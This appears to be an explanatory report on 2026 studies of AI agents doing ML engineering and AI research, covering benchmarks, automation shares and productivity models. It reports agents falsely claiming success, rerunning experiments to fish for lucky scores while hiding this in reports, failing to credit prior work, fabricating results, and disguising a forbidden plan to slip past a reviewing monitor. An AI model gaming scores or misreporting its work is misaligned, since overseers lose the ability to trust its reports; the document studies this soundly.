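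Yuan and colleagues also had two models predict their score before each round of training. On the search task, GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions were off by 0.64 points on average. This small error is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because scores often change little between rounds and the paper doesn't compare the predictions with simply guessing the previous score.

Curation-Bench, by Feiyang Kang and colleagues, also fixes the training recipe while an agent searches for better ways to select data. According to Yuan and colleagues, it focuses on the scaffold and on how agents explore possible policies. AutoDataBench keeps the scaffold the same and compares language models, so the two benchmarks measure different things. The difference is similar to that between the earlier experiments on search policies and comparisons of models.

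Records of the agents' work may also be useful as training data. Yuan and colleagues mixed them into the data for a 14-billion-parameter coding model, where they made up 1.6% of the text in one stage of training. The model's score on a test of repairing software in several programming languages rose from 27.7% to 33.3%, but the researchers trained only one model with the records and one without. Some of the gain may come from imitating stronger models, whatever task those models were doing.

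### Putting a model into service

Packaging bundles the finished model with the code and library versions it needs to run on another machine. A serving program then receives a customer's data and returns the model's prediction. This program has to compute every column exactly as the training program did. For example, if the training program counted the days from a customer's last order to the end of the month, but the serving program counts to the current day, the model receives different numbers for the same customer without the program crashing.

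Monitoring is difficult because the retailer must wait three months to learn who left. In the meantime it can look for drift, a change in the incoming data. One common measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of customers in group i when the team trained the model and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 50% of customers had ordered within the past 30 days, 30% between 31 and 60 days ago, and 20% earlier than that. If the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%, the index is about 0.14. A common rule of thumb is to investigate above 0.1. The index can't distinguish a real change in shopping habits from a delivery strike or a fault in the order database.

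A deployed model also changes the data that people later use to judge it. If marketing sends a coupon to a customer the model flagged as likely to leave, and the customer stays, the prediction looks like a false alarm. The retailer can avoid this by sending no coupon to a small random group and measuring the model's accuracy on them. If an agent doesn't know about the coupons and retrains the model on all recent records, the model would learn that these customers were never at risk.

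Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one fails. The team has to restore both the old model and the code that prepares its columns, because an old model running on new columns can perform worse than either version.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can get published research code to run on a fresh machine, which is one part of packaging. Of its 51 tasks, 25 come from AI and machine learning. The agent receives a paper, its code and a Linux machine without graphics drivers, and has 10 to 60 minutes to get the code running. A hidden program then runs a shortened version of an experiment from the paper. Success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

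In 102 of the 181 failed attempts, the agent stopped by itself before running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it reported success. One agent, which had to set up a method for fine-tuning language models, tested it on a toy model, saw it work and declared the job finished. The hidden program then ran the paper's experiment, which failed because a library was missing. Wang and colleagues treat such cases as errors of judgment about when a task is complete. But they told the agent to "run a simple test" without specifying the experiment that the hidden program would run. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these failures.

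### Why most tests pass and most tasks fail

*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from Oracle, covers more of the work of running a model, which is usually called MLOps. The researchers built 212 tasks from 31 public code repositories, including one for predicting which customers will leave. They used 25 tasks to develop the benchmark and scored agents on the other 187. The tasks fall into seven groups: data pipelines, calculating columns, training, serving, monitoring, release controls, and changes that connect several stages.

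In one of the connecting tasks, the agent has to build a release process for a model that forecasts hospital waiting times. The process must block a new version if its error is more than 2% higher than the old version's, or if one request in twenty takes longer than half a second. It must also record which version to restore if something goes wrong.

For each task, a language model wrote a reference solution and a plausible but faulty one, for example a release check that never blocks anything. The model then wrote tests that the reference passes and the faulty version fails. Other tests check that the agent hasn't broken existing functions. Engineers audited the new tests for ten tasks and judged that they covered the stated requirements for nine. The paper gives no figure for how often the tests reject a correct solution.

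The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 31.2% of tasks (95% confidence interval 25.0% to 43.1%) and passed 68.7% of the individual tests. The completion rate is much lower because an agent must pass every test for a task to complete it, and each task has about seven. If an agent had a 68.7% chance of passing each test independently, it would complete only about 7% of tasks (0.687⁷). Codex completed more because its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

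The 68.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 57% of the tests check existing functions, and an agent that changed nothing should pass nearly all of those. The other five agents passed between 31% and 53% of all tests, which is less than the unchanged code should pass. Broken imports probably explain much of this, because a program that can't load fails every test that uses it. Imports were the main problem in a fifth of Codex's failed tasks and in about a third of the tasks that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 failed. Codex's most common problem, in 57% of its failures, was code that ran but did the wrong thing.

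The completion rate is usually the more useful number for a business. A serving program could pass six of seven tests but give a customer with a missing date a risk of zero, and the retailer might not notice the error for months.

### OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs

OpenAI's account of its own systems is far more positive. According to *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), a July company post, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the production kernels, the code that runs a model's mathematical operations on GPUs. OpenAI says this and related kernel work cut the total cost of serving its models by 20%. If the saving applies to every request, the same budget can serve 25% more requests.

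Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a smaller model that predicts the next few word fragments so that the large one can check them together. This improved the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 20% includes this gain, so the two figures can't simply be combined.

The evidence for the 20% saving is thin. OpenAI doesn't report the earlier cost, the period covered, how it measured the saving, how many of Sol's attempts failed or how much time engineers spent on the project. It does name a tool, FpSan, that helps check whether the new kernels compute correctly. A day later, OpenAI wrote more cautiously in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the kernel work "helped reduce" the cost and that Sol did it "within a human-led process". OpenAI also announced price cuts of 80% and 20% for two smaller models,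 but the cuts don't confirm the saving because prices also depend on competition and profit margins.

The claim is still plausible, because kernels are unusually well suited to agents. An engineer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the outputs, and time each one. Failed attempts do little harm if engineers catch them before release. Every failure lowers the score on a benchmark like MLOps-Bench, while a company can report only the improvements it kept. Agents can therefore have a low completion rate on the benchmark and still produce a large saving at a company.

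### Agents, tasks or missing context

Some low scores are poor measures of what agents can do because the benchmarks are faulty. On ELT-Bench, where agents build pipelines that move and transform business data, the best agent produced only 11.3% of the required tables correctly. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that a later review found benchmark errors, including wrong reference answers and overly rigid scoring programs, in most of the failed transformation tasks.

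Faulty tasks can't explain all the failures, though. On DeployBench, the researchers' setup scripts passed all 51 tasks, and with the same scaffold, the best model solved more than six times as many as the weakest. The agents that broke imports on MLOps-Bench had access to the whole repository. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, and both studies tested models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced with stronger ones.

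Missing context is harder to assess. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark tasks usually contain more explicit requirements than real requests. This makes the benchmark easier than the job, but an employee can also ask a colleague what a column means. The strongest agents don't seem to lack general expertise. Chen and colleagues tested 15 combinations of their strongest agents with seven toolkits, most of them specialised in machine maintenance or signal data, and scores fell by 0.7 points on average. In the air-handling case, the agents needed one particular fact about how people had scheduled the faults.

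García-Carrasco and colleagues came closest to measuring the value of context when they gave some models a summary of how the input files were organised. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the summary helped less than being able to open the files and run code. An agent can find out how files are organised by looking at them, but it can't learn from a table of past customers that the service team only phones people after they have left.

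## Engineering tasks and open-ended research

An agent on the retailer's project can ask a colleague when the service team phones customers. In research, often nobody knows the answer yet.

In an engineering task, somebody has already fixed the goal and the way to measure it. "Predict correctly for more than 80% of held-out customers" is an engineering task, even if it takes a clever new method. In open-ended research, the researcher also has to choose the question and judge the answer. Suppose a retailer asks why its customers leave. An analyst must turn this into a question she can test with data, such as whether late deliveries drive people away. She may find that customers with late deliveries do leave more often, and then has to notice that most of them live in one region, where a competitor has just opened. If the delivery idea fails, she has to decide without a score when to drop it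 and look for a better one.

Earlier tests of research skill mostly measure engineering. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven automatically scored machine-learning problems under time limits. In PaperBench, described in Scale AI's *OpenAI’s PaperBench*, agents must reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 conference without the authors' code, and are graded on 8,316 separate outcomes. People chose the problems in both tests and had already solved the ones in PaperBench.

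### Searching for a new training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also requires agents to come up with an idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, were each given 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to find a new post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Their methods were scored against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. A score of 100% would mean that an agent's method improved on the baseline by as much as SDPO did.

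The task combines engineering and open-ended research. The agents had a metric to raise, but they also had to decide which ideas to allocate compute to and when to abandon one.

By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But its method made training significantly slower, and the baseline could have used the extra time to train more. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to copy earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

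Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, the same selection error that inflates the score of the best of 48 scripts. Their transcripts show that they knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described their methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had built on.

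Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and these had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't credit the method, although it had searched the starting code for its name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original score, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole problem. The agents also had trouble putting a known idea into practice, which is closer to engineering.

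### Two papers that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They found researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them. An agent received the main research question from each paper and had to write its own paper on it. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

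One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other resembles the retailer's monitoring problem. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a type of model for tables, becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the true answers. The alarm also had to ignore harmless changes in the data.

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. They had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 to spend on the language model. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

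The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The trouble came afterwards, and the logs contain five kinds of failure:

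| Failure | Example from the logs |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a publishable result needs | Both agents dropped good hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | When AI reviewers found a basic flaw, the agents added caveats or claimed less, and kept the flawed design |
| Little backtracking | The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, with more than 100 hours left |
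| Poor awareness of time and money | The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers ran past the page limit, which would have disqualified them at the conference |

The TabPFN agent eventually argued that its failed attempts showed there was nothing useful to find inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few detectors can't show that every detector would fail.

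Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The agent improved on the earlier attempts by using real data that had changed over time, but its experiments were again too small and its paper made no new contribution. It also budgeted badly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left when it found a candidate worth testing. The two Opus runs had instead spent too little, only $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

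### Ten alignment failures with a score

Agents running the same Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had them work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents work on one failure in parallel. Each reads a survey of the literature, proposes a training method and writes it up, trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sends the model to a separate program for scoring. The results go to a leaderboard and a forum that all five can read. The search lasts up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

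closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model behaves well in 40% of cases and the trained one in 70%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The program takes the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Closing 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another gives 0.3 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

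For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods also nearly always helped in longer conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the failures without eliminating them. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The test favored the agents, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat the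 result as a direct comparison.

A fairer experiment compared 30 searches that began from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, but the agents in both groups had read the same literature and followed it closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a published technique by training the model on better answers that it had written itself. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the benchmark scores were as good or better, but the auditor's results improved for one failure and got worse for another.

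In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% with the AI auditor, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably a little too high because the agent used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts.

All of this is engineering by the definition above. People picked the ten failures, built and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. The agents had a lot of freedom within those limits but never had to decide what counted as success.

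### Misleading reports

Older agents often produced unusable results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 201 research tasks from conference workshops and found that coding agents fabricated results or reported invalid ones in about 80% of cases. Fabrication is less prominent in the 2026 studies, but readers still can't trust the agents' reports without checking them.

Anthropic's agents also reran unchanged methods in the hope of a better score. One wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and 26 of the 39 involved such reruns. In others, agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only the cheating the monitor caught. It is a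 share of individual attempts, so it can't be compared with the result from InnovationEval, whose researchers judged two final reports and found both misleading. Anthropic's agents also had to describe each method before seeing its score, and a monitor compared the description with the code.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in the shadow evaluations, where there was no score to inflate. The agents dropped their more exciting claims when the experiments contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught all five. But an honest agent can still mislead readers, as in the TabPFN paper, where a sweeping conclusion was based on a few failed attempts.

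In an experiment on the research platform alphaXiv, agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in 12 weeks, mostly about AI. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the researchers found agents often overstated null results and overlooked errors in code when the evaluation relied on the text of a paper alone. One laboratory set up a journal whose agent editors and reviewers also ran the code, and they caught flaws that text-only reviews had missed.

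### Is checking the difference?

Opus 4.8 succeeded at Anthropic and failed in the shadow evaluations, so the choice of model can't explain the contrast. GPT-5.6 Sol had similarly mixed results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI says that Sol chose the training settings and GPUs for a smaller model and ran its post-training script from a brief prompt. Sol did poorly at inventing a training method, which is a different task.

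An obvious explanation is that agents do well when a program can check their work. With Anthropic's leaderboard, agents did not have to make several of the decisions that went wrong in the shadow evaluations. The leaderboard showed which ideas had failed and which deserved more work, and an agent that had wasted half an hour could start again in a fresh session. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important.

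InnovationEval fits this explanation less well, because its agents had a score and still failed. One reason may be how much compute each attempt takes. At Anthropic, 150 half-hour attempts took about 75 GPU-hours of training, a fortieth of the InnovationEval budget, and the agents learned something from each one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on failures that show up only during days of work, because each test would take so long. The score also has to be accurate enough that rerunning an old method rarely improves it.

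The two experiments also set very different standards. Anthropic compared its agents' methods with an untrained model and with first-draft human ideas. Epoch's baseline was already strong, and its target was a finished paper by people who had been able to test and revise their idea. Closing a quarter of the gap counts as a success in Anthropic's experiment, while achieving 15% of SDPO's gains counts as a failure in Epoch's. The results would contrast less if both studies used the same standard.

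Agents can come up with new ideas when a task has a clear score. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new techniques, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule. The researchers ran each solution 200 times, so luck probably had little effect on the results. Progress therefore depends on the model as well as on a clear score. Tasks that are easy to check can also still be hard to do. OpenAI's own agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models, even though engineers can test that code.

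A good part of the difference therefore comes from whether results can be checked quickly and accurately. None of these studies ran the cleaner experiment of giving the same agents the same research problem and varying only whether they see a score.

The worst case for unsupervised research is an error that nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some alignment research is so hard to judge that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors, and people would wrongly believe that they had made a model safe. Experts easily recognised the bad papers in the shadow evaluations, but papers with these errors could look good.

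### How much weight the failures can bear

Two rejected papers are almost no evidence about the success rate. The collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed gave a median guess of a 30% chance of acceptance, and an agent with that chance would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. The logs are better evidence because similar mistakes recurred across models and scaffolds. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu and colleagues (2026) had also found impatience and poor resource management in older models.

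In the alphaXiv experiment, which offers many more cases, people chose the broad themes and the agents chose the hypotheses. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of recent human papers, according to Times Higher Education. Two AI judges also scored 202 of the agents' papers without knowing who had written them, according to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The agents averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, but 7.05 for novelty, against 7.45. The judges rated the text, so a paper that only sounds careful could score well on rigour. The gap in how often studies introduced something new makes it less likely that the results of the shadow evaluations were due to an unlucky choice of two questions.

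The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of them were also coauthors of the study, whose core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. If blind reviewers liked the papers better, the scores of 1 and 2 would have to be raised, but this would not change the unused budgets and early end to exploration recorded in the logs, or the extra pages in the papers.

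InnovationEval depends on a single comparison paper, SDPO, which may be unusually good. If a typical paper's gains were a third as large as SDPO's, Sol's 15% would become 45%. Using more papers could therefore change the percentages a great deal, but Sol's method would still be borrowed and Fable 5 would still have no improvement.

Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's best models could do. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused some outside testers' prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether this affected InnovationEval.

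Developers have since released stronger models than the ones in the main experiments, so the results describe agents of mid-2026. More reasoning already improved the papers in the shadow evaluations, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models of a year earlier would have. On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI reported that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard it expects of its employees on real tasks from its work. Those tasks differ from inventing a training method, so it remains unknown whether the newer models would do better at InnovationEval. Epoch can't find out by rerunning the same test, because a model that already has information about SDPO doesn't have to discover it.

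## Share of the work done by agents, and the productivity of researchers

An agent that can't invent a good training method may still write most of a laboratory's code. AI companies regularly publish figures for the automation share, which is the share of work done by agents. Uplift, the gain in what people produce, matters more for the pace of research. It is also much harder to measure, and the automation share alone isn't enough to calculate it.

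### Counting lines of code

If the retailer's programmers wrote 1,000 lines of code a day before they had agents, and agents now write 80% of the team's code, the team might still produce 1,000 lines a day, with agents writing 800 of them. The programmers would then have time for other work. Or the programmers might still write 1,000 lines while agents add another 4,000. The team would then produce five times as much code as before, but a lot of it may be useless.

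Google puts the AI-written share of its new code at 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts that company's share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged into production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's work and because ordinary programs generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude. Google and Anthropic measure different things, so their figures are a poor guide to which company has automated more.

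Both shares also weight every line equally, so a one-line fix that rescues a training run counts for less than a long file of routine tests.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, on which AI "leads" a task at level 4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. Claude didn't reach level 5, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured.

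Part of the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when a person can stop directing each step, so a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks to level 4 at once. The person might not save much time if she then has to check the result more carefully.

Anthropic derived the index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that misjudges whether a task is finished could make the same mistake when it rates the work. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each measure themselves using their own definitions, and outsiders rarely see the underlying records.

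### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published more detail than the others about whether agents finish what researchers ask them to do. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine agents' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and look for evidence of the outcome. The company left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the results in either direction, since successful runs may be easier or harder to identify from the records than abandoned ones.

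An agent could succeed by this measure even if a person had stepped in. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI therefore reported a more useful figure, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

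The rates differ widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
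| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Staff noticed that attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This fits with the 72% for technical questions.

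An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can save a researcher a lot of time or almost none, depending on how long its results take to check. Suppose a task would take her three hours, and she has to do it herself whenever the agent fails. If she can tell in 15 minutes whether the agent succeeded, she spends 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours per task on average, a speed-up of 1.6. If checking takes an hour, the speed-up is only 1.15, and if it takes more than about 83 minutes, the agent slows her down. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

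OpenAI also warns that the rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and that this choice may have changed as the models improved. Suppose a researcher gives agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks. At the rates in the table, the agents succeed at 52% of them. If she then learns that they are better at monitoring and makes that four-fifths of the tasks, the success rate rises to 68%, although the agents have not improved. But researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

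Some failures aren't the agents' fault, either, because researchers sometimes assign ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools an agent relies on can break. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards for this reason.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate. Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks from Anthropic's staff in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are instead of by length, and a Claude model judges whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction, so readers can't tell from the two sets of figures whether Anthropic's agents do better than OpenAI's.

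### Who had the ideas

Agents could complete most of the tasks in a project without contributing any of its main ideas. When OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they mostly credited people. According to the Russian article, researchers in post-training and safety attributed all the main ideas to humans, although models had helped to carry them out. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of the solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

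These are recollections, and credit is hard to assign when a researcher has exchanged hundreds of messages with an agent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a footnote to a post that the company's latest models have already had meaningful design input from AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The two accounts are compatible if most of the AI's contribution was in pretraining, or in details that researchers don't regard as main ideas.

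OpenAI's usage data also show agents doing little of the planning. When the company sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did much of it.

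OpenAI's staff think they are still better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher believed they could still pick the more promising ideas but doubted this would last.

Anthropic tried to test such judgment directly. It found 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked it to propose the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

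It is fairly easy to improve on a researcher's decision when that decision is known to have been wrong. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The first test is still useful for comparing models, and its results suggest that their judgment is improving.

### Amdahl's law

Even if agents became extremely fast at part of the work, people would still need time for the rest. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project used to take one unit of time and that a share s of it becomes k times faster. The part that hasn't changed takes 1 − s, and the faster part takes s/k. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

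1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.8. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, the speed-up is 5.3. When only a share s of the work gets faster, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s), however fast that share becomes. This limit is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

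In the first case, the unchanged half of the work now takes up 89% of the remaining time. Doubling the speed of coding again, to 16 times the original, would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.9. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, engineers already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now reviews every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this automated review on past incidents at claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

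Amdahl's law also shows that Anthropic's index is a poor measure of uplift, because the same index value is consistent with very different speedups. Assume that the 26% of work that Claude leads now takes no human time, that 64% is at level 3, and that the last 10% takes as long as before. If AI makes the level 3 work 1.5 times as fast, staff work 1.9 times as fast overall. If it makes that work three times as fast, they work 3.2 times as fast.

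### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but few people do once part of it takes less time. If a researcher spends five hours coding and five hours on everything else, and her coding becomes eight times faster, she could do 1.8 times as much of both in the same ten hours. She might instead keep coding for five hours and produce eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work.

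The researcher's speedup depends on which list of tasks is used to measure it. Her old list would take 5.6 hours with AI instead of 10, which makes her 1.8 times faster. Her new list takes 10 hours with AI and would have taken 45 without it, 40 of them for the code, which makes her 4.5 times faster. Economists have the same difficulty measuring the cost of living when a product becomes cheaper and people buy more of it.

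If she chose the new mix because it was worth more to her project, her uplift should be at least 1.8, since she could have done 1.8 times her old work. It should be no more than 4.5, since she could have done the new work without AI in 4.5 times the hours. Both limits assume that twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. A survey question about how long today's tasks would have taken without AI gives a figure close to the upper limit.

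Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work, which Anthropic says nobody would have done by hand. This suggests that the fixes, though useful, were worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

### Eight times as much code

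At Anthropic, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that the true gain is still probably more than twofold. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as

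Y = C^a × N^(1−a)

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose that a was one half, that eight times as much code really means eight times as much of value, and that AI helps with nothing else. The uplift is then √8, or about 2.8.

This formula, known as Cobb–Douglas, makes a specific assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore also tried a more general model in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are more like butter and margarine. If AI makes coding k times faster per hour and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift U and the increase in code M are

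U = (½ k^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = k^σ × U^(1−σ)

Setting M to 8 gives:

| Substitution, σ | Speed of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work. If code can't easily replace it, researchers spend less time coding once coding is fast. They must then be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, and they have many more hours for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller increase in speed is enough to explain the eightfold output.

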